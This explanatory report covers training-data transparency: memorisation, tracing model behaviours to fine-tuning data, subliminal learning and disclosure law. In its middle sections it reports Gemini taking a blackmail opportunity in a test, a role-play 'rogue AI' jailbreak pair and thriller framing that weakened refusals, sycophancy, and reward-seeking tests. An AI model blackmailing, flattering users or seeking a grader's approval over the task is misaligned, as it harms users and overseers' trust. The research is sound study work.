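### Changing the pressure to memorise

Researchers can also leave the data alone and change the training objective. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, combined the usual loss with a sharper version:

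$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}$$

The sharp loss is calculated by dividing the model's raw token scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one scores 1 lower than the other. The standard loss is about 1.3 and the sharp loss is about 10. If the correct token scores 1 higher instead, the standard loss is about 0.31 and the sharp loss is about 0.00005. The sharp loss therefore penalises wrong predictions heavily and is close to zero for right ones.

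The team trained six kinds of model at six values of α. For each of five benchmarks, they put 50 questions and answers into the training data and held out 950. As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by roughly 3 to 38 points, depending on the model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-out questions stayed about the same. The effect was generally stronger in larger models. Because only 5% of the questions leaked, even a 38-point gain on them would raise the overall score by less than two points.

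This produces models that differ in how much they have memorised but hardly at all in how well they answer new questions. Such models would be useful for testing methods of detecting memorisation. Why this works is less clear. In the example above, the sharp loss pushes up a trailing correct token about 14 times as hard as the standard loss does and barely pushes a leading one, which is the opposite of Zhang and Emami's explanation that it mainly reinforces predictions that are already confident. It may work by correcting the same mistakes more strongly than the standard loss does each time the leaked questions recur.

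### Watching a skill appear

A model suite is a family of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Pythia has been the standard suite since 2023, but its largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a modern counterpart, Olmicro, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. According to Ai2, pre-training the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, so many university groups could afford to train it again on altered data.

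Checkpoints can show the order in which a model learns skills. For the MathCAMPS study, described in Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman wrote thousands of questions, each tied to a skill in the US school mathematics curriculum, and tried them on successive Olmo checkpoints. Skills tended to appear in roughly the order schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, although the training data was not arranged that way. Even strong models sometimes failed when a follow-up question changed one number.

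A model may learn arithmetic before algebra just because simple sums are more common in the corpus, so the order doesn't show that it builds algebra on arithmetic, as pupils do. Longer problems also leave more room for error. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 80% of one-step problems but only 33% of five-step problems (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). As its accuracy per step improves, it will seem to learn one-step problems first even if the skills don't depend on each other.

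Checkpoints alone provide only observational evidence, but they reduce the computation needed for experiments. Ai2 suggests branching from an Olmicro checkpoint to test a different recipe. To test the idea about algebra, researchers could continue training two copies of an early checkpoint, one with arithmetic exercises and one with other text in their place, and compare how quickly each learns algebra.

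Because the order of the training data is public, researchers could also track performance on individual questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a batch of text becomes much more predictable right after the model trains on it, and that much of this gain then fades. If performance on one question jumped just after its text appeared in training, that would suggest recall, while a gradual rise on all questions of that type would suggest a general skill. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps may miss the jump, since it could fade between them.

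Larger reruns are possible too. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) repeated Olmo 3's main pre-training and the next stage on Google's chips, and matched the original on held-out tests. Someone with that much computing power could repeat the run with a group of documents removed.

### Models with a cut-off date

A model trained only on old text can't have memorised anything invented later, provided the text is dated correctly. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained such a "vintage" model, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested a series of vintage models on the HumanEval programming problems, with some Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. The vintage models did far worse than equivalent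 models trained on the modern web, but improved slowly with scale.

Every correct program was either one simple line or a slightly changed example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that copied the function and changed symbols at random might also make that change in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made that change rather than a useless one.

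To measure the effect of training on old text, the team trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic tasks. The vintage model did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning errors. In a separate experiment, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, rising to 70% after simple cleaning. The modern wording of the questions may also matter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that removing modern topics from a benchmark made no significant difference for most models, and suggests that the style of the questions lowered their scores.

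Text from after the cut-off got into the vintage models trained by Levine and colleagues, although they call such models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a document has the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnote. Newer transcription software can also insert modern phrases that aren't on the original page. *A Language Model from 1913* traces one leak to journals and other serials that began before 1913, because the filter used a date that let later volumes through.

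Fine-tuning is another way in. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) counts a text as leaked if it occurs in the data for either stage:

$$t_r = \max\{t_r^{\text{pre}},\, t_r^{\text{ift}}\}$$

Here, t is 1 if text r was in the pre-training or instruction-tuning data and 0 otherwise, so both terms must be 0. Levine and colleagues took their first fine-tuning examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works, but then used Claude to judge the model's answers and to generate conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in listicles.

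Adapting a modern model to an earlier period doesn't remove everything it learned from later text. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) found that conventionally adapted models meant to represent the years before the pandemic had learned the words "coronavirus" and "COVID-19".

How much a leak matters depends on the test. A model won't learn Python from a few pages about the United Nations, so the programming result probably still holds. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A handful of misdated physics papers could invalidate that experiment.

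### Would larger models behave the same way?

Nearly all these models are small, so findings from them may not hold for larger ones. A line fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but the line was extrapolated only from 1.4 to 2.7 billion weights, and it predicted an average over many tasks rather than memorisation or a single skill. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers use a different mechanism from standard attention, so findings about its internal workings may not apply to other models, even those of the same size.

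Larger models memorise text from fewer copies, as both Hubble and the ten-experiment run showed, but larger corpora dilute each copy, which reduces memorisation. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

Dilution also depends on the number of copies staying the same. A web crawl ten times as large may contain ten times as many copies of a famous book or test, so its share of the corpus wouldn't fall. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on far more text than Llama 1 65B and still memorised much more of *Harry Potter*.

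## Can a behaviour be traced to the fine-tuning data?

When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller Olmo 3 base model picks ketchup 72% of the time and pesto 5%. After imitation and preference training, it picks pesto 67% of the time and ketchup 6%, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). The change came after pre-training, so searching the pre-training corpus can't fully explain it.

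If the developer publishes the example answers and preference pairs from the first two steps of fine-tuning, anyone can read them. Reinforcement learning leaves a less complete record because the model learns from its own attempts. Even if the developer publishes every practice problem, readers can't see the text that changed the model unless the developer also saved and published those attempts.

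Training steps can also push a model in opposite directions. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model mentions that it may be taking a test. The rate was about 1% during pre-training, rose substantially with imitation, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. *Where do LLM values come from* found that imitation made the smaller Olmo 3 model safer and preference training made it less safe. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pre-training and imitation together, not to reinforcement learning, but doesn't claim that this holds for other models. Reinforcement learning can still have large effects, since even random rewards raised Qwen2.5's mathematics scores.

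### Predicting the effect of preference training

Researchers at the company Goodfire tried to work out what a set of preference pairs would teach a model before training on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of preference training:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

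Here π is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward implied by the preference pairs, and β limits how far training moves the model. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 2β higher, it ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. The reward is a single number that combines everything the preferred answers have in common. If the preferred answers are more helpful and also happen to contain more links, the model learns to add links.

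To separate these ingredients, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the imitation part of Dolci, Olmo 3's public fine-tuning data. They broke the model's internal activity into concept-like features and grouped those that tend to be active together. They then ran the answers from Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs through the model. For pair i and feature group m, let u be the share of the group's features active in the chosen answer minus the share active in the rejected one. For a set B of pairs on similar topics, the predicted effect is

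$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose in pairs about weapons, the rejected answers activate 80% of the features for refusing and the chosen answers activate 10%, so u averages −0.7. If u averages −0.1 in the other pairs, then Δ is −0.6, and training should make the model refuse requests about weapons less often. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because chosen answers may activate more features of every kind just by being longer.

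The team then ran the preference training and measured how the model's answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes across feature groups (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicted effects on particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

The R² of 0.9 shows that the features capture the difference between chosen and rejected answers well. But the test prompts also came from Dolci, and preference training is designed to move a model towards the chosen answers, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model will behave on unfamiliar prompts.

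### From a behaviour to its examples

The most serious prediction was that preference training would weaken the model's refusals, and standard safety tests confirmed it. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, someone claims to be writing a thriller and asks how a character would make a Glock handgun fully automatic. The model refused before preference training and tried to help afterwards.

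The researchers traced part of this change to individual pairs. In one, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that finds a dealer in some substance. The chosen answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses. The loss of safeguards appeared in Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion weights, although the largest model was trained on a different preference dataset. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

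Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. Filtering removes the offending examples. Reward shaping keeps them but changes the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A negative λ encourages the behaviour instead. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the gain in general ability.

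Reward shaping can push a model further than its data would, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the suspected examples caused the problem. Removing the examples and retraining is a more direct test. For example, Dolci contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answers are stories with this scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. When the team filtered out the matching pairs, preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the imitation data, which may have taught the behaviour earlier.

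The team studied three other behaviours tied to particular prompts: flattering people who ask nonsensical physics questions, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing web links on sensitive topics. The best repair reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and that reduction was only partial.

As a check, the researchers planted a behaviour whose cause they knew. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, which led the model to bring up goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions. The repairs greatly reduced these mentions. But a planted behaviour with obvious keywords is much easier to trace than flattery.

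Goodfire sells software that uses these methods, so it has an interest in the results, but other researchers can check them because the data is public. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen, a lead author of the paper, as saying the team "didn't have to guess" which parts of the process mattered, because they could change one and compare the result with the official Olmo checkpoints.

### When deleting examples doesn't help

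Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to trace. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 showed after imitation training, including using bold text, giving left-leaning answers and telling people that their feelings are valid. To save compute, they trained a version of the model on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the imitation data. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by apparent contribution, using methods that ranged from a language-model judge to influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

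For every habit except refusal, removing the top-ranked fine-tuning examples generally reduced the habit no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training answers didn't reduce the share of the model's answers that used bold.

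The ranking methods could find a narrow cause. Training on risky financial advice makes a model behave badly in general. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest cut the rate of bad behaviour from 18.7% to zero, while removing examples at random cut it only to 13.9%.

They suspect that most of the habits already existed in the model before imitation training, as parts of a general "assistant" character that any examples of an assistant at work could bring out. Training on coding problems alone supports this, since it also produced the habits, again except for refusal. The next-to-last stage of pre-training had included conversations and worked reasoning, so the model had already been trained on examples of assistants.

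The experiment was small, though. Its model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published one, so its habits may have been harder to measure. The result still fits Goodfire's difficulty with the fan fiction, since removing examples from one stage can't undo what the model learned in an earlier one.

### Gemini trained on Olmo's prompts

A comparison of Gemini and Olmo suggests another reason why deletion fails. In June 2026, Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and their team published Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report on three traits of Gemini:

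- Date confusion: asked to summarise documents dated 2026, the model doubts that it is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone and takes it.
- Negative emotion: after repeatedly hearing that it is wrong, the model expresses distress, which another model rates from 0 to 10.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's imitation data and prepared four sets of answers to them. One was the original, written by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The team trained the base version of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on each set. The prompts and the starting model were the same every time, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the answers.

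Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model was trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on Olmo's original answers. Training on answers from Kimi or GLM also moved the model towards the behaviour of the model that wrote them. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, whoever wrote the answers, so it may depend on something in Gemini's own training prompts.

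The team next looked for the prompts that affected each trait. They picked the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date to study date confusion, and the 540 for which either answer involved role-play to study blackmail. The table shows the same pattern for both traits.

| Selected prompts (5–7%) | All other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Gemini answers | Yes |
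| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Yes |
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | No |

The second and third rows are surprising because replacing Gemini's answers to the selected prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts along with their answers had almost no effect. If a developer had found and filtered out the 734 date examples, the confusion would have remained, even though the answers in them can cause it.

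However, replacing the date examples removes Gemini's answers and also adds others that presumably treat the dates as normal. When the examples are deleted instead, nothing shows the model how to handle a date in 2026, and it seems to rely on the rest of Gemini's answers. The second row alone therefore doesn't prove that the date examples caused the trait. The fourth row is better evidence, because there Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait.

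The role-play explanation for blackmail is less certain. Almost every subset the team tried affected blackmail, including 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused to answer, which made up less than 1% of the mix. Several parts of Gemini's data can apparently produce the trait, and role-play may be just one of them. Google DeepMind can't say whether the trait spreads from mild examples that the filters missed or the model infers a whole character from the answers and adopts it.

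### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers like 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trains only on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

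*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared student models whose teacher models had been made to love something with students whose teachers had been made to hate it. The student named the owl as its favourite 9% of the time when the teacher loved owls and 0% when the teacher hated them. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. The topic was the same for both teachers, so the numbers they generated to train the students must have carried something about the teacher's attitude as well as the topic.

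The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why that helps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change δ, and let J describe how the model's output on some text changes with each weight. The teacher's output on that text then differs from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that brings the student's output closer changes its weights by

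$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the size of the step. The student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about, and usually move closer. If the two models start from different weights, J is different for each and the guarantee disappears.

The signal is fragile even between matching models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the training text destroys it, and that some animals transfer much better than others. The paper compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles its instruction into the numbers. Only a student that scrambles in the same way can recover the instruction, and a slightly altered sequence may lead it to something else. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*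 attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. If that is right, ordinary fine-tuning may be less susceptible to the effect.

The student does not always pick up the same trait as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher told to love one colour can make its student more likely to name a different colour, sometimes with a larger increase than for the original. A tester who checks only for the teacher's favourite colour would miss this.

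Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains its results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Gemini's answers were also ordinary text, with plenty of visible content for a student model to learn from.

### Who wrote the answers?

Someone could read every example in these datasets and still miss the cause of a behaviour. The student models that came to prefer owls were trained only on numbers. With Gemini, the date examples looked like the cause of the confusion, but deleting them changed almost nothing.

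Olmo 3's brand preferences are also hard to trace to its fine-tuning data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that the model develops them during preference training. Across all 260,000 pairs, the chosen answers name the brands it came to prefer only three times, and the rejected answers name them once. The model may have picked up these preferences from indirect associations in the text, or from the preferences of whichever model wrote or judged the answers.

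The second possibility can be tested for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project, because a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated its preference data. Preference training moved the Tülu model's choices towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The researchers had all of Tülu's data, but they could only approximate the rater's favourites because they had to ask the current release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version that rated the data.

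*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the sources of Olmo 3's preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. Ettinger and colleagues wanted a strong contrast because just using better models to write the answers hadn't improved results. But training can then reward any habit that the larger Qwen model has and the smaller one lacks, whether or not anyone wanted it.

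Preference data may have made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. The rate at which it sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after preference training, and training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Goodfire found little overall change in sycophancy with its own tests, so the size of the effect depends on the test. Goodfire also found few clearly sycophantic answers in the data outside the physics examples, so the cause is hard to find by reading the data.

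Ai2 can publish everything it trained on, but not what Qwen or GPT was trained on. If Olmo 3 copied a habit from Qwen3-32B, researchers can't trace it into Qwen's training data, because only the model's weights are public. They can still run Qwen3-32B, have it answer new prompts and test whether the habit transfers. With a closed model, they depend on the company continuing to offer the same version. A record of which model and version wrote or judged each example may therefore be as useful as the example itself.

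### Before and after reinforcement learning

Checkpoints can partly make up for missing text from reinforcement learning. If the developer publishes the weights from before and after this training, researchers can give both models the same test and attribute a difference in the results to the training, even if they can't tell which of the model's attempts caused it.

One such test looks for "reward seekers", models that have learned to seek a grader's approval instead of doing the task. OpenAI, which developed the test with Apollo Research, describes first training a model on invented documents about its grader's preferences. The documents might say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while an EU law requires ordinary for-loops. The model can't satisfy both, so its code shows which it follows. Researchers repeat this from successive checkpoints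 to see whether reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to follow the grader.

Outsiders can't repeat this on OpenAI's unpublished checkpoints, but they can on Olmo 3's. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project published on 4 December, tried this and did not replicate the original effect. That is mildly reassuring about Olmo 3, but a single small project can easily miss a weak effect, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may differ too much from OpenAI's to produce it. vigji released the code, the invented documents and every test output, so someone with more computing power could repeat the test on a larger scale.

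## How much do developers disclose, and would less than the full corpus be enough?

Few developers publish enough for tests like those on Olmo 3. The table shows what some developers had released by early December 2026.

| Models | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, Comma | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus | Yes | Scripts for collecting it |
| Prelude 9B | Yes | Yes, except for the final phase |
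| DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude, Gemini | No | No |

The European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B, the newest of the open models, on 2 December. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), the model trained on about ten trillion tokens, and the consortium is still preparing the data from the last two trillion for publication. This missing fifth matters more than its size suggests, because the Hubble models retained texts from the end of training best. Someone who searches the published data for a test question and finds nothing can't rule out that it appeared in the final phase. But researchers can at least compare checkpoints from before and after that phase to test whether the model learned to reproduce the question during it.

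Most leading open models come with weights and little else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI's definition of open-source AI requires.

The European Open Source AI Index ranks YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the index, distinguishes four things a developer can disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them, so a model can count as having open data even if nobody can search its corpus.

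### Rebuilding a corpus from a script

A script that downloads pages from a list of web addresses may not collect the same text twice, because owners edit and delete pages. Whole datasets can also disappear, as Books3 did after a copyright complaint. Suppose 5% of pages change or vanish each year. After three years, about 14% of the corpus would be different (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.14). A test question found in a corpus rebuilt this way was probably in the original too, unless someone added it to the page later, but a question that isn't found may have been on one of the lost pages.

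Scripts that draw on a dated snapshot of Common Crawl are safer, because the archive keeps each page as it was, but the developer has to name the snapshot. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed developers' descriptions of their data and found that most developers mention Common Crawl without giving the version. Olmo 3's data came from 104 snapshots, so the name "Common Crawl" alone doesn't identify which pages a developer used.

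### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models aren't exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

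Developers must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They have to name large public datasets, describe their other sources and summarise the top 10% of web domains by amount of text supplied. They don't have to disclose the exact mix or any individual work, and they report the total amount of text only by ticking one of three very broad ranges.

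Compliance has improved but is still incomplete. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models without a meaningful summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running count, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. IBM's Granite 4.2 and Writer's Palmyra X6 are among those 46, although IBM and Writer had two of the three highest scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), where the average was 40.69 out of 100. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

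California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to the public there. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge didn't rule it constitutional. xAI appealed, and a decision was expected before the end of the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

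### One summary, three questions

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026), OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text and named one public dataset, Common Crawl. It gave categories, such as "legal and government resources", instead of domain names. The Commission's notice asks for domain names but also for a "summarised narrative form", and OpenAI might cite the second request to defend leaving the names out.

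Some popular benchmarks were probably in the training data, because the sources include web pages and public code repositories, where such benchmarks are easy to find. OpenAI mentions filtering for quality, safety, duplicates and personal information, but not for test questions. The dates are more useful, because a test written after training can't have leaked. But the phrase "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" doesn't exclude later data. The model went on sale in the EU on 3 September, so a test first published after that can't have been in the original release's training data, though it may be in the data for later versions.

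One could count how often a fact occurs in Common Crawl, but the count might be far from the number of times a model saw that fact in training. For example, Olmo 3's developers discarded most of the documents they started with and repeated some text in the final mix. OpenAI keeps its filters and proportions secret.

Estimating which documents shaped an answer takes both the documents and the weights, and OpenAI publishes neither. According to the summary, OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so one could look for the source of an odd habit by testing whether those models have it too. But OpenAI also used specialised models that it doesn't name, including some from other companies.

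The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives OpenAI's section on public datasets 7 out of 100 for usefulness and Apertus's section 100. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the grading method, which is meant for people such as copyright holders. Even a summary with a perfect score wouldn't help answer the second and third questions, because the template doesn't require counts or documents.

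### Why developers keep the data private

Copyright is an obvious reason to withhold a corpus, though developers have little cause to say so. If a corpus were published, authors could find their books in it and sue. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of the summaries it read in August mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits. Avoiding such lawsuits is a poor excuse under EU law, since one stated purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Comma's developers avoided the problem by using openly licensed text, but nobody has shown that such text would be enough for a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

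xAI's argument is about trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also says disclosure would hand competitors a "roadmap", as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. Jacqui Irwin, a member of the California Assembly, argued in the bill's analysis that people could use the information to compare AI systems. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief to the appeals court, adds that large companies control what the public knows about systems it increasingly depends on.

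Developers can reasonably treat the exact data mix and the filters as trade secrets, because these are expensive to get right and easy to copy. The argument is much weaker for facts such as whether the training data contained the MMLU benchmark, since a competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing.

Privacy is a better reason for withholding some of the data. OpenAI may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and it shouldn't publish those conversations. But their privacy doesn't justify keeping the web pages in the training data secret. A developer can also report whether a test question occurs in private conversations without showing the conversations to anyone.

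A corpus may also contain dangerous information, for example about biological weapons. Even if all of it is already online, a searchable collection would make it easier to find. Some developers try to remove such text before training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of such topics in some studies but was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. They find these results hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed. Developers could publish that number without any danger.

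### Options between a summary and the corpus

If a copyright holder asks about a web domain that the summary doesn't list, the Commission recommends that the developer say whether it took training text from there. This is voluntary, and knowing that a developer crawled a website doesn't show which of its pages remained after filtering.

A developer could instead offer a search service over its private corpus. Users would send a phrase and learn how many times it appears, but would not see the documents. An infini-gram index takes about 7 bytes per token, so 10 trillion tokens would need about 70 terabytes, a minor expense for a company that can train on that much text. The service would find copied test questions and count statements of a fact in any wording the user thought to search for. It would miss reworded test questions unless it also searched by meaning.

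The service would still expose some text. A user who knows how a document begins could recover the rest by trying possible next words until one matches, then repeating the process. The developer could refuse to report phrases that occur only a few times, but that would hide a leaked test question, which may well be that rare. Limiting the number of searches per user seems better.

A hashed index wouldn't require the developer to answer queries at all. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that always comes out the same for the same text but is very hard to turn back into it. The developer would publish the hashes of every run of 13 tokens in the corpus, and a tester would check whether the hashes of a benchmark question were among them. A Bloom filter, a compact way of storing such a list, needs

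$$\frac{\log_2(1/p)}{\ln 2}$$

bits per entry, where p is the chance that it wrongly reports a match. For p = 1%, this is about 9.6 bits, or 12 terabytes for 10 trillion entries. A question of 50 tokens contains 38 runs of 13, so one accidental match is quite likely, but 38 are practically impossible.

Hashes are useless for finding paraphrases, since changing a comma changes the hash. They also protect privacy less well than they seem to, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. If a run of text consists of a known name and address followed by a phone number, a computer could try every possible number.

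Both options rely on the developer to index everything. Outsiders could catch some omissions by looking for long passages that the model reproduces but the index lacks, though near-copies in the data might explain a few of these.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who only see a model's answers can easily miss problems and can't reliably explain the ones they find. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors access to other material, such as the training data, code and documentation. They suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface, so that the weights never leave the company.

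The table shows how far each option would go towards answering the three questions.

| Option | Was this benchmark in the data? | How often does this fact occur? | Which documents shaped this answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Only ruled out by date | No | No |
| Check of a web domain | Only whether the developer used the site | No | No |
| Hashed index | Exact copies | Exact wordings, if it includes counts | No |
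| Search service | Exact copies, and rewordings if it searches by meaning | Yes, for wordings the user tries | Only possible sources |
| Auditor with the corpus | Yes | Yes | Only possible sources |
| Auditor with corpus and weights | Yes | Yes | Estimates, at great cost |

So a search service would be enough for much of the research on leaked test questions and on how often a fact appears in a model's training data. Tracing an answer to the documents that influenced it takes far more than search. Even a coarse map of influence for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 37,000 hours of processor time, and the leading models are presumably much larger.

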